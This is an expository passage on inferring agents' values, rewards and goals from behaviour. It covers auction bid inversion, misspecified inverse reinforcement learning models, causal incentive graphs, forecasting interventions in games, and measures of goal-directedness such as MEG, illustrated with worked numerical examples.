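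Suppose a bidder has value $v$ and bids $b$. Let $H(b)$ be the probability that every rival bids less than $b$, and $h(b)$ the rate at which this probability rises with $b$. The bidder's expected profit is $(v-b)H(b)$. Raising the bid slightly makes winning more likely, but it also makes winning more expensive. At the best bid these effects cancel out, so that $(v-b)h(b) = H(b)$, which gives

$$v = b + \frac{H(b)}{h(b)}.$$

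The analyst can estimate $H$ and $h$ from past bids, so this rule assigns a value to every bid.

Take two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If your rival bids half their value, then $H(b) = 2b$ and $H(b)/h(b) = b$. The rule then gives $v = 2b$, so your best bid is also half your value, and it is an equilibrium for both of you to bid this way.

Now suppose both bidders in fact bid 0.8 of their value. Their bids are uniform between 0 and 0.8, so $H(b) = b/0.8$ and $H(b)/h(b)$ is again $b$. The analyst again doubles each bid, so the inferred values are 1.6 times the true ones and range from 0 to 1.6.

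This leads to a bad reserve price. If the bidders play the equilibrium, a bidder whose value $v$ is above an announced reserve $r$ bids $v/2 + r^2/(2v)$. A seller with no other use for the object wants to maximise average revenue, which is $\frac{1}{3} + r^2 - \frac{4}{3}r^3$ and is highest at $r = 0.5$. For values between 0 and 1.6, the best reserve scales up to 0.8, so the analyst recommends 0.8. If bidders with values below the reserve stay out, the object goes unsold 64% of the time, compared with 25% at a reserve of 0.5.

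The effect on revenue depends on how the bidders react. Suppose they keep bidding 80% of their value, or the reserve price if that is higher.

| Announced reserve | Revenue the analyst forecasts | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.473 |
| 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.288 |

The analyst expects revenue to rise by a quarter, but it falls by almost half. Correcting the values wouldn't fully fix this, because an analyst who knew the true values but still assumed equilibrium would set a reserve of 0.5 and lose 11% of the revenue. For these bidders, actual revenue is $0.533 - 0.479r^3$ for reserves up to 0.8, so the seller does best with no reserve.

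Nothing in the old bids would have warned the analyst, whose model gives the right distribution of bids and the right revenue without a reserve. But auctions with different numbers of bidders can reveal the problem. With $n$ bidders who all bid a fixed share of their value, $H(b)/h(b) = b/(n-1)$, so the analyst multiplies each bid by $n/(n-1)$. If the number of bidders has nothing to do with how much they want the object, the inferred values should have the same distribution in small and large auctions. For bidders who always bid 0.8 of their value, they don't:

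| Bidders | Inferred value ÷ true value, if all bid 0.8 of their value | The same, if bidders are risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.08 |

With five bidders, the inferred values are exactly right because bidding 0.8 of one's value happens to be the equilibrium. An analyst who validated the method on five-bidder auctions would find no errors, but could then infer badly wrong values from auctions with two bidders.

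The last column is for bidders who make no mistakes but whose utility is the fourth root of their profit. They would rather win a small profit often than a large one occasionally, and in equilibrium with one rival they bid exactly 0.8 of their value. So overbidding doesn't by itself show that bidders are failing to optimise, because the analyst may have assumed the wrong utility. The analyst could tell the two kinds of bidder apart in auctions with more rivals, where they behave differently. Without a reserve, a seller facing two risk-averse bidders also earns 0.533, and any reserve reduces that too. Assuming the wrong utility therefore does about as much damage here as wrongly assuming optimality.

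The analyst can make the inference safer by assuming only that each bidder earns at least a certain share of the best expected profit available, given how the others bid. Against a rival who bids 0.8 of their value, a bidder whose own value is at most 1.6 and who bids a share $x$ of it earns $4x(1-x)$ of the best expected profit. The bidders here have $x = 0.8$, so they earn 64% of it.

If a bidder whose true value is 0.25 bids 0.2, an analyst who assumes that bidders earn the maximum will infer a value of 0.40. Assuming that bidders earn at least 90% of the maximum gives a range of 0.30 to 0.58, which still excludes the true value. Assuming at least 64% gives a range of 0.25 to 1.00. At this tolerance, a bid above 0.512 puts no upper limit on the value, because the bidder wins more than 64% of the time. The weaker assumption therefore avoids a false conclusion only when it is so weak that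 the range of possible values is too wide to choose a reserve price.

### Rewards inferred from the wrong model of behaviour

Programs that infer rewards from behaviour make the same kind of assumption. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem in general terms. A behavioural model $f$ turns a reward into a policy, like the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Suppose an agent with reward $R$ actually behaves according to some other function $g$. The observer sees the policy $g(R)$, believes in $f$, and settles on a reward $\hat R$ for which

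$$f(\hat R) = g(R).$$

In the auction, $f$ is bidding half one's value and $g$ is bidding 0.8 of it. More data doesn't help, because this equation already describes what the observer concludes from unlimited data.

Most programs use one of three behavioural models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy. Boltzmann rationality applies the logit rule to the total reward the agent could expect after each action if it acted optimally from then on. Under maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly. Skalse and Abate point out that all three models are much simpler than people are, and cite Orsini and colleagues, who found detectable differences between human data and data generated from these models. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone could build a completely accurate model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains. It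 therefore matters how wrong a model can be before the conclusions drawn from it become unsound.

Their answer is that a wrong model is harmless exactly when the agent's real behaviour is what the model would predict for an equivalent reward. (This assumes that a correct model leads to an equivalent reward.) For example, suppose a mouse follows the logit rule with $\beta = 1$ and the observer assumes $\beta = 2$. The observer then infers that cheese is worth half as much to the mouse as it really is. This error is harmless because halving every reward changes no preference. The observer also still predicts the mouse's behaviour correctly, because that behaviour depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward. The error in the auction does harm because it inflates the value of the object but not the value of the money that bidders pay for it.

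The observer can also be wrong about how patient the agent is. Suppose a mouse can have a small piece of cheese now or a large one 50 steps away, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. The small piece is worth 1 to it and the large piece would be worth 2 if it were equally close. At a distance of 50 steps, the large piece is worth only $2 \times 0.97^{50} \approx 0.44$. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would explain this by inferring that the large piece is worth about 0.72 when close. This explains the mouse's behaviour in the original experiment perfectly. But if both pieces are equally close, the observer expects the mouse to choose the small one, and it chooses the large one. (The mouse examples here are constructed.)

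Whether an inferred reward is equivalent or close to the true one depends on how one compares rewards. An earlier analysis by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used the straight-line distance between them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this distance can be huge for rewards that rank all policies the same way, such as a reward and a thousand times that reward, and tiny for rewards that rank them in opposite ways, such as a very small reward and its negative. They add that Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that many of their results require strong log-concavity, a technical condition they leave mostly unexamined.

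Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that ignores differences that don't affect how policies rank. They had shown that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when one can turn one into the other by a combination of three changes:

1. Multiply all rewards by the same positive number.
2. Give the agent a bonus for entering a state and take it back when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. This is called potential shaping.
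3. Move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, and 1, the maximum, if one is the negative of the other. Using this measure, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

The noisy mouse with $\beta = 0.1$ wants cheese, but heads right only 51% of the time at $q = 0.9$. Suppose it also has a slight habit of turning left, which reduces this to 49%. An observer who knows $\beta$ but not the habit infers that cheese is worth −1 to the mouse instead of 1, the largest possible error. If $\beta$ is 2, the same habit reduces the frequency from 69% to 67%. The observer then infers that cheese is worth 0.89, and so still correctly concludes that the mouse wants it.

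Skalse and Abate call a model robust only if the error stays small for every reward the agent might have, and one nearly indifferent mouse is enough to violate that. Their conclusion therefore doesn't mean that small mistakes in a model usually produce large errors. Their standard is the right one for someone who needs a guarantee. A slight habit is less of a problem for someone studying an agent with strong and obvious preferences, though they could still be badly wrong about something like patience.

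In another respect their measure may be too lenient, because it compares rewards in only one environment. For the third change in the list, suppose the observer adds 1 to the reward for heading right and ending up on the right, and subtracts 3 from the reward for heading right and slipping to the left. At $p = 0.75$ the average change is $0.75 - 0.75 = 0$, so the observer can't tell the altered reward from the original by watching the mouse, and the distance between them is 0. But if the ice changes so that $p = 0.5$, the altered reward makes heading right worse by 1, while a mouse that only wants cheese is indifferent. An observer with a correct model of behaviour could therefore learn the altered reward and wrongly predict how the mouse will behave on the new ice. They can avoid this by considering only rewards that depend on where the mouse ends up, and not on where it was heading. Skalse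 and Abate's framework allows such restrictions, but they have to come from outside the data.

Errors about the agent's surroundings also matter. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that misjudging which options an agent had can be catastrophic, and Viano and colleagues, who proposed a method to reduce the damage from misjudging the effects of actions.

### Leaving an agent out of the graph

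An analyst can also go wrong by overlooking that part of a system adapts. Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, where many systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained to estimate accurately.

In the actor-critic model, the actor's action $A$ influences a state $S$, which determines a reward $R$. The critic produces a list $Q$ of reward estimates, one for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it takes, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $W = -(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when that estimate equals the reward. The correct graph therefore contains two agents. The critic adapts directly to changes in how actions affect the state. The actor's utility depends only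 on the critic's estimates, so the actor adapts indirectly, when those estimates change.

Suppose an analyst draws the critic as the only agent and treats the actor as a fixed part of the environment, since the actor just follows advice. To test whether a system has an incentive to influence the state, analysts usually check whether the state lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. In this graph, the critic's estimates affect its utility only by changing $Y$. Neither the state nor the reward lies on that path, so the analyst concludes that the system isn't trying to influence either of them. Kenton and colleagues consider this conclusion plainly wrong, because the system as a whole chooses actions for the reward they bring.

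The mouse's game shows what the analyst misses. Suppose an actor and a critic control the mouse, and the actor tries both directions often enough for the critic to learn about each. At $q = 0.9$ the critic estimates 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left, and the actor mostly heads right. If the cheese moves so that $q = 0.1$, the estimates swap and the actor switches to the left. An analyst who thought the actor was fixed would expect the critic to revise its estimates while the mouse kept running to the right. (The application to the mouse is constructed.)

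The two-agent graph prevents this mistake but doesn't answer the analyst's question, because the path-finding method was designed for a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a new notion of incentive would be needed to capture the combined influence of the actor and critic. Alternatively, the analyst can draw the whole system as one agent that chooses $A$ in order to obtain $R$. This graph is also correct, and the state lies on the path from the decision to the utility. The analyst can therefore safely leave out the critic's estimates, but makes a mistake by including them while treating the actor as fixed. More generally, Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanisms adapt other than those of the decisions.

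The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent adapts when it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues discuss a model by Langlois and Everitt in which a human can override an agent's decisions. If the agent is optimal, its decision rule will generally depend on how the human overrides it, so the graph should have an arrow from the override to the decision rule. Suppose there is no ice, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and a supervisor reverses the mouse's chosen direction 80% of the time. A mouse that heads right then gets the cheese 26% of the time, and one that heads left gets it 74% of the time. An optimal mouse would learn to head left in order to be sent right. But a mouse that takes no account of the supervisor would keep heading right. An analyst who drew the arrow because optimal agents need it would expect this mouse to work around the supervisor, which it never does. (These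 numbers are also constructed.)

### Forecasts of announced and unannounced changes

The auction analyst's forecast failed even when the values were right, because it relied on a false assumption about how bidders would react to the reserve price. In causal games, this assumption is an explicit part of the model. Hammond and colleagues call it a rationality relation. For each decision, the relation takes the mechanisms of all the other variables, including the other agents' decision rules, and returns the set of decision rules that the agent might adopt. The usual relation returns the best responses. Others return every rule within $\epsilon$ of the best, or require the agent to choose at random or to minimise its utility.

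To forecast the effect of an announced change, the analyst changes the relevant mechanism and looks for combinations of decision rules in which each agent's relation allows its rule, given all the rest. Several combinations may qualify, so the forecast is generally a set of outcomes. For an unannounced change, the analyst keeps the existing decision rules and works out what they lead to under the new conditions. If the analyst has observed those rules, this requires no assumption about why the agents follow them.

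Suppose the seller in the auction secretly decides to reject all bids below 0.5. The bidders don't know, so they continue to bid 0.8 of their value. The object goes unsold when both values are below 0.625, which happens 39% of the time, and average revenue is 0.40. The analyst who thinks that values go up to 1.6 and that everyone bids half their value makes the same forecast, because both results depend only on the distribution of bids. The analyst's two errors cancel out as long as the bidders keep their rule, but no longer do so once the seller announces the reserve.

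Even for an unannounced change, the analyst must have seen how the agents behave in the situations it creates. In the job market game, if nobody has ever gone to university, the analyst can't have seen how the firm treats graduates.

Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends the worker to university with probability one half, regardless of temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery, it knows that a degree gives no information about temperament, so its best response is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25. But suppose the firm follows a fixed rule of hiring graduates and rejecting everyone else. This rule is a best response when every worker goes to university, so the firm looks optimal. Under the lottery, the firm rejects half the applicants, and the worker's expected utility is only 1.75. If a few earlier workers had missed university for unrelated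 reasons, the analyst could have seen that the firm rejects non-graduates, and would have correctly forecast the effect of an unannounced lottery. The forecast for an announced lottery would still be wrong, because the analyst would replace the firm's observed rule with a best response.

The analyst could allow for this by loosening the relation. If the firm accepts any rule within 0.1 of the best, it might reject up to 10% of applicants, and the forecast becomes a range from 3.75 to 4.25. To include the firm with the fixed rule, the analyst would need a tolerance of 0.5, which gives a range from 1.75 to 4.25. (Hammond and colleagues provide only the figure for best responses.)

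Mishra and colleagues allow for cases where only some agents learn of a change. The analyst can then use the observed rules of the agents who don't know about it, and needs a rationality relation only for those who do.

### A forecast for insurance prices

Hammond and colleagues apply their method to a policy question. Home insurers in the UK attracted new customers with low prices and then raised the prices at renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, proposed banning insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The regulator expected fewer customers to switch, renewing customers to pay less, switching customers to pay more, and customers as a whole to be better off.

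The model has two firms and one representative customer, who values a policy at £296. Supplying it costs a firm £206. The customer has a 72% chance of being "savvy", which means they can switch firms at a cost of £38; otherwise they never switch. They have a 60% chance of starting with the first firm. The firms don't know which kind of customer they face. Hammond and colleagues assume that everyone plays an equilibrium without randomising, and that the equilibrium would survive if the others occasionally made mistakes.

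Before the ban, each firm charges £206 to new customers and £244 to its existing customers, which is just low enough to keep the savvy ones. After the ban, according to the model, the first firm charges everyone £288 and the second £250. Fewer customers switch, and those who do pay more, as the regulator expected. But renewing customers also pay more, and the average customer is about £29 worse off. If the regulator also eliminates the cost of switching, both firms charge £224 and customers are £20 better off than before the ban.

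Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified and that their assumption about equilibrium isn't truly realistic. The forecast for the ban seems to have a more serious problem, which is that its prices don't satisfy that assumption. At £288 and £250, savvy customers of the first firm are indifferent between staying and switching. Suppose they stay. For every 100 customers, the second firm then has 40 and makes £1,760. By cutting its price to £249, it would attract the first firm's savvy customers and make about £3,580. Now suppose they switch. The first firm is left with about 17 customers and makes about £1,380, but by cutting its price to £287 it would keep all 60 and make £4,860. If only some of them switch, at least one of the firms still gains by cutting its price by a pound. So these prices aren't an equilibrium of the game as Hammond and colleagues describe it. (This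 check is not in the paper.)

The forecast also depends on how sophisticated the firms are. If each firm reacted to the ban by charging everyone the average of its old prices, £225, nobody would switch and every customer would pay £19 less than before. This pricing rule is invented and perhaps too simple, but it changes the forecast from a loss of £29 to a gain of £19 with the same customers, costs and ban.

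### Making the equilibrium part of the model

In equilibrium causal games, a 2026 framework by Dadgostari and Nazemi, the modeller must state the equilibrium concept as part of the model, such as Nash equilibrium or the logit form of quantal response. If there are several equilibria, the modeller must also state which one the players select. An intervention can change payoffs, a mechanism, the set of players or the selection rule, and the modeller then solves for the equilibrium again.

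When the players' reactions are linear, the calculation is short. Let the vector $x$ contain the players' actions, the matrix $B$ describe how each action responds to the others, and $u$ contain influences from outside. In equilibrium $x = Bx + u$, so

$$x = (I - B)^{-1}u,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, demand is linear and costs per unit are constant. A firm that maximises profit cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit its rival makes. If a subsidy leads the first firm to produce one more unit at any given output of its rival, the formula says that in the new equilibrium the first firm produces 1.33 units more and the second 0.67 less, a total increase of 0.67. But if the second firm in fact ignores its rival, total output rises by 1. (This example and the next are constructed.)

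An analyst can estimate how each firm responds to the other, instead of assuming that $B$ comes from profit maximisation, if the firms' outputs have varied enough in the past for reasons the analyst understands. The forecast then doesn't depend on optimality, though it still assumes that the firms' responses will stay the same.

Dadgostari and Nazemi show that this may not work if the analyst observes the players only indirectly. Suppose each measurement is an unknown mixture of the players' actions, and the analyst also doesn't know who responds to whom. In the stable linear systems they study, passive observation leaves $B$ completely undetermined whenever there are at least two actions. The analyst has to change how individual actions respond to the others and watch the results. With $d$ actions, and under further conditions, it takes $d$ such interventions to recover $B$, or $d - 1$ if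 the one action left alone directly affects all the others.

Solving for an equilibrium also doesn't show that the players will reach it. Dadgostari and Nazemi give a power-grid example in which the equilibrium exists and the formula applies, but repeatedly adjusting each variable to the others moves the system further away from the equilibrium. The same can happen with two players. Suppose the first raises its action by 1.5 for each unit of the second's, while the second lowers its action by 1.5 for each unit of the first's. If something raises the first player's action by 1, the formula gives a new equilibrium in which the first player's action is 0.31 higher and the second's 0.46 lower. But if the players take turns to respond, the first goes to 1, the second to −1.5, the first to −1.25, the second to 1.88 and the first to 3.81, and the swings keep growing. The forecast is therefore wrong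 even though each player follows its assumed reaction exactly.

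## Measures and bounds that allow for imperfect choice

The efficiency index and the looser bounds on bidders' values both let an agent fall short of the optimum by a stated amount. An observer can instead measure how well a goal predicts the agent's behaviour at whatever level of competence fits best. MacDermott and colleagues define such a measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

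### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or its right, then moves towards it or away from it. There is no ice. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The mouse approaches the cheese 80% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.6. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of expected utility that a mouse could attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
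2. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
3. Subtract the score of a uniform guess.

The first step needs the most random policy because many policies have an average utility of 0.6. For example, a mouse could always approach cheese on its right but approach cheese on its left only 60% of the time. Wanting cheese doesn't explain why it would treat the two sides differently. The most random policy with the same average utility avoids such unexplained differences and approaches the cheese 80% of the time on either side. The most random policy at each level of utility follows the logit rule, with a different $\beta$ for each level.

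To score a prediction, take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each move and average over the mouse's moves. The 80% policy predicts this mouse best, with a score of $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. A uniform guess scores $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The difference is 0.19 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A mouse that always approaches the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$, the maximum for a choice between two actions. In general,

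$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D} \right) \right],$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the most random policies, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent knows at decision $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of actions it has there.

The score measures how strongly each move favours the goal over coin-tossing as an explanation. Ten typical moves by the 80% mouse, eight towards the cheese and two away, favour it by about 7 to 1. Ten moves by the perfect mouse favour it by 1,024 to 1. (The odds follow from the definition.)

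Allowing every level of competence also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If the observer instead fixed $\beta$ at 1, the perfect mouse's prediction score would be −0.13, and doubling the utility would improve it to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour and preferences would be the same.

### Reflexes, minimisers and means

Because $\beta$ can be negative, a mouse that approaches the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19. For the same reason, the mouse with the inborn right turn scores 0.69 both as a perfect maximiser when the cheese is mostly on the right and as a perfect minimiser when it is mostly on the left. An observer who computed the score separately in each condition would not notice that the mouse doesn't adapt.

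The observer can fix this by requiring the same $\beta$ in both conditions. A mouse that wants cheese should then turn right in one condition and left in the other, and the reflex mouse makes the predicted turn in only one of them. If the observer gives both conditions equal weight, the best single $\beta$ is zero, and the reflex mouse scores 0. A mouse that finds the better side 80% of the time in both conditions still scores 0.19. Both scores are calculated from the definitions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying their measure under interventions for this kind of reason, but leave it to future work.

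Unlike the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, doesn't require the observer to sort variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues draw two causal diagrams of the mouse that sees the cheese, one with mechanisms and one without. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the diagram with mechanisms, though the causal structure is essentially the same in both. MEG gives the same answer for both diagrams.

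The measure is worse at telling ends from means. Suppose a decision and a target are independent given some variable that lies between them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, if we allow any utility over the variable and any over the target, behaviour is at least as goal-directed towards the variable as towards the target. The mouse on the ice, which couldn't see the cheese, meets this condition. Its final position scores at least as high as the cheese, even if the mouse cares about position only as a way of getting cheese.

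Letting the mouse see the cheese solves this. A perfect cheese-seeker then goes left half the time and right half the time, so no preference for a square predicts its moves better than a coin toss. The score for position is 0, while the score for cheese is 0.69. (The application to these mice is again constructed.)

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent gets a reward of 10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

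The first experiment used agents that pick a random move with probability $\varepsilon$ and the best move otherwise. As expected, the score for the real reward fell as $\varepsilon$ rose. An optimal agent scored 37.8, while the score was 2.4 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.20 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and almost nothing above that. A 10% chance of a random move therefore removed nearly all the evidence of goal-directedness.

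The paper doesn't discuss this drop. It probably happens because a logit agent makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas these agents step off a cliff as readily as they take a slightly longer route. Only a low $\beta$ makes such serious mistakes plausible, but a low $\beta$ predicts the agent's good moves badly. If so, an agent can score low because its mistakes don't fit the logit model, even if it makes few of them.

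In the second experiment, the agents were optimal but the goal region varied from one to four squares. MacDermott and colleagues also trained a neural network to search for the utility over squares that best predicted the behaviour.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the real reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
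| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward generally falls as the region grows, though it rises slightly from three squares to four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to. Similarly, passing a budget test is weak evidence that a shopper is maximising utility if random shoppers usually pass it too.

The score for the best utility found stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. The agent therefore appears to want only those squares, and an observer who picked the utility with the highest score would infer too narrow a goal. The search can also miss the best utility. With one goal square, it found no utility that scored as high as the real reward, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

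### What the score depends on

The result depends heavily on which variables the observer includes. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility over its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Conversely, an agent may score low only because the observer left out the variables its goal depends on.

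Nearly identical policies can also get very different scores. Suppose two agents would behave in the same way everywhere except at the start, where one goes into a maze with cheese and the other into an empty room. The first has many chances to show that it wants cheese. In the empty room every move is equally good, so the second agent's moves add nothing to its score. (The rooms are invented, but MacDermott and colleagues describe the problem.)

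To calculate MEG, the observer must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, not just record the agent's behaviour, because they need to know what the most random policies would achieve. MacDermott and colleagues expect that the calculation may be intractable in large environments.

### Agents against devices

MEG compares a goal only with random choice, so any behaviour more regular than that may score well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead compares a goal with a mechanical rule. It describes a "device" by how it maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour, the probability that the system is an agent rather than a device. The paper illustrates the method with an object moving around a small grid.

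A goal can be the more probable explanation in this comparison. Suppose a mouse lives in a maze with ten junctions, each with two exits, and always takes the exit that leads to the cheese. As a device, the mouse is a table that lists an exit for each junction, and there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such tables. As an agent, it might want to reach any of ten places, each of which requires a different set of exits. If all tables are equally likely, and all goals are too, the behaviour has probability 1/1,024 if the mouse is a device and 1/10 if it is an agent. An observer who started with even odds would then be 99% sure that the mouse is an agent.

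With only one junction, half the tables and about half the goals would fit the behaviour, so the observer would learn almost nothing. The answer also depends on the prior probabilities. Turning right at every junction is a very simple table, so an observer who gave simple tables more weight might well attribute the behaviour to a device.

According to MacDermott and colleagues, Orseau and colleagues weight utilities by simplicity and assume that agents take the best action except for occasional random ones. Their method therefore allows for only this kind of imperfect choice. It also estimates how likely a system is to be an agent, not how goal-directed it is, so an observer could become almost certain that a system is an agent even if it usually fails to get what it wants.

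### Even an optimal agent can be unpredictable elsewhere

All these scores describe behaviour in conditions the observer has seen. Suppose an observer knows that an agent maximises a given utility exactly, and that the agent has accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions in the environment where it learned. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in other environments.

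Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease. Out of every 100 patients, 40 have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all 40, and treatment 0 works for 20 of them. Each treatment works for 20 of the other 60. The AI has all this information. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The problem is to predict which treatment the AI will choose for these patients.

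Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, but the AI has never seen how the treatments work on the 60 patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. Perhaps some hidden trait causes both their unhealthy blood pressure and a bad reaction to treatment 1 once it is corrected. Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap between two actions as the difference in their expected utility, calculated with the agent's own model of the new situation. Among the 40 patients, treatment 1 is ahead by 20. Among the other 60, the AI could believe anything from "only treatment 0 works" to "only treatment 1 works". The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore between

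$$0.20 - 0.60 = -0.40 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80.$$

The gap in favour of treatment 0 has the same range with the signs reversed, so its lower bound is −0.80. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the gap in favour of the other is certain to be positive. Neither lower bound is above zero, so the AI might choose either treatment.

More generally, let $s$ be the share of past cases in which the new condition already held, and let $g$ be the lead of one action in those cases, as a share of all cases. The lower bound on the preference gap is then $g - (1 - s)$. Since $g$ can't be larger than $s$, the observer can rule something out only if the new condition already held in more than half of past cases. (This follows from the theorem of Bellot and colleagues when, as here, the agent observes nothing before it chooses and its choice doesn't affect the condition.)

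Seeing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. But if the AI learns that blood pressure will work differently but not how, the lower bound is −1 for every pair of actions, so past behaviour is uninformative.

Assumptions about the agent's model of the world can help much more. If the observer knew that the AI believes no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, the AI would expect treatment 1 to work for everyone and treatment 0 for half of the patients. The preference gap would be exactly 0.50, and the observer could predict treatment 1. (This case is constructed, though Bellot and colleagues discuss a weaker assumption of the same kind.)

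### Loosening the assumptions about the agent

Bellot and colleagues recalculate the bounds for agents whose beliefs are slightly wrong, and for agents that pursue something slightly different from the stated utility.

| What the observer assumes | Lower bound on the gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lower bound on the gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs and the stated goal | −0.40 | −0.80 |
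| Approximately accurate beliefs and the stated goal | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Accurate beliefs and a related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |

In the second row, the AI may misplace up to 10% of the probability when it estimates how often each outcome occurs. Bellot and colleagues found these bounds by trying many random sets of beliefs, which can miss the most extreme sets. Calculating the bounds from the definitions instead gives −0.60 and −0.90.

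In the third row, the AI has its own idea of health, but whenever the medical test that defines the stated utility indicates health, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. The bound changes from −0.40 to −0.64, mostly because this assumption doesn't cover patients whose test indicates illness, and the AI might consider some of them healthy. Even if the AI agreed about every patient whose test indicates health, the bound would be −0.60. An observer who could also limit disagreement about the patients whose test indicates illness would get a tighter bound.

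Suppose the AI chooses imperfectly, reliably rejecting an option only if another is better by more than some tolerance $\lambda$. This doesn't change the lower bound on the preference gap, but the observer can now rule out an option only if that bound exceeds $\lambda$ instead of zero. With a preference gap of 0.50, for example, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if the tolerance is 0.30 but not if it is 0.60.

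The mouse that ignored differences of up to 0.5 fits this description, but a logit agent doesn't, because it sometimes picks the worse option however large the difference. The observer could at most bound how often it does so.

### What low regret reveals about an agent's beliefs

An observer who can watch an agent adapt to many changes can also infer what it knows from its choices. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove this for almost all decision problems of a certain kind. If we know completely how an optimal agent would respond to a large family of interventions, we can determine the causal graph of everything that affects its utility, and all the probabilities. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under each intervention, its responses determine an approximate model. The model's error is zero at $\delta = 0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$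 for small $\delta$.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a mouse picks one of two boxes and gets whatever is inside. When the kitchen is open, the cook puts the cheese in the right-hand box with probability $\theta$, unknown to the observer. The observer keeps the kitchen open, leaves the cheese where it is in a fraction $m$ of rounds, and moves it to the left-hand box in the rest. The mouse knows $m$. The right-hand box contains the cheese with probability $m\theta$, so an optimal mouse switches to it when $m\theta$ passes one half. If the mouse switches at $m = 0.625$, then $\theta = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.

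A mouse with a regret of up to $\delta$ might switch a little early or late, since choosing the wrong box costs little near the switching point. If the true $\theta$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. If $\delta$ is 0.10, it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89, so doubling the regret roughly doubles the error. Weak causal links can get lost in this error. If closing the kitchen lowered $\theta$ only to 0.78, a regret of 0.05 would be enough to hide that the kitchen matters. (The boxes are invented; Richens and Everitt give the general result.)

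The theorem assumes that the observer knows the utility, so it can't by itself show that the agent optimises that utility. But the observer can use it to expose a false claim that the agent does. If the mouse switched at $m = 0.4$, the same calculation would give $\theta = 1.25$, which can't be a probability. Either the mouse isn't trying to get the cheese, or its regret near that point is at least 0.20.

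The theorem covers only cases where the decision doesn't change anything else that affects the utility. It applies to choosing a box but not to running across the ice, where the mouse's heading changes its position.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that the theorem doesn't show how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. He also describes a later result by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that pursue goals with many sequential steps. An algorithm can recover the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for goals with $n$ steps. This scaling holds even for agents that usually fail.

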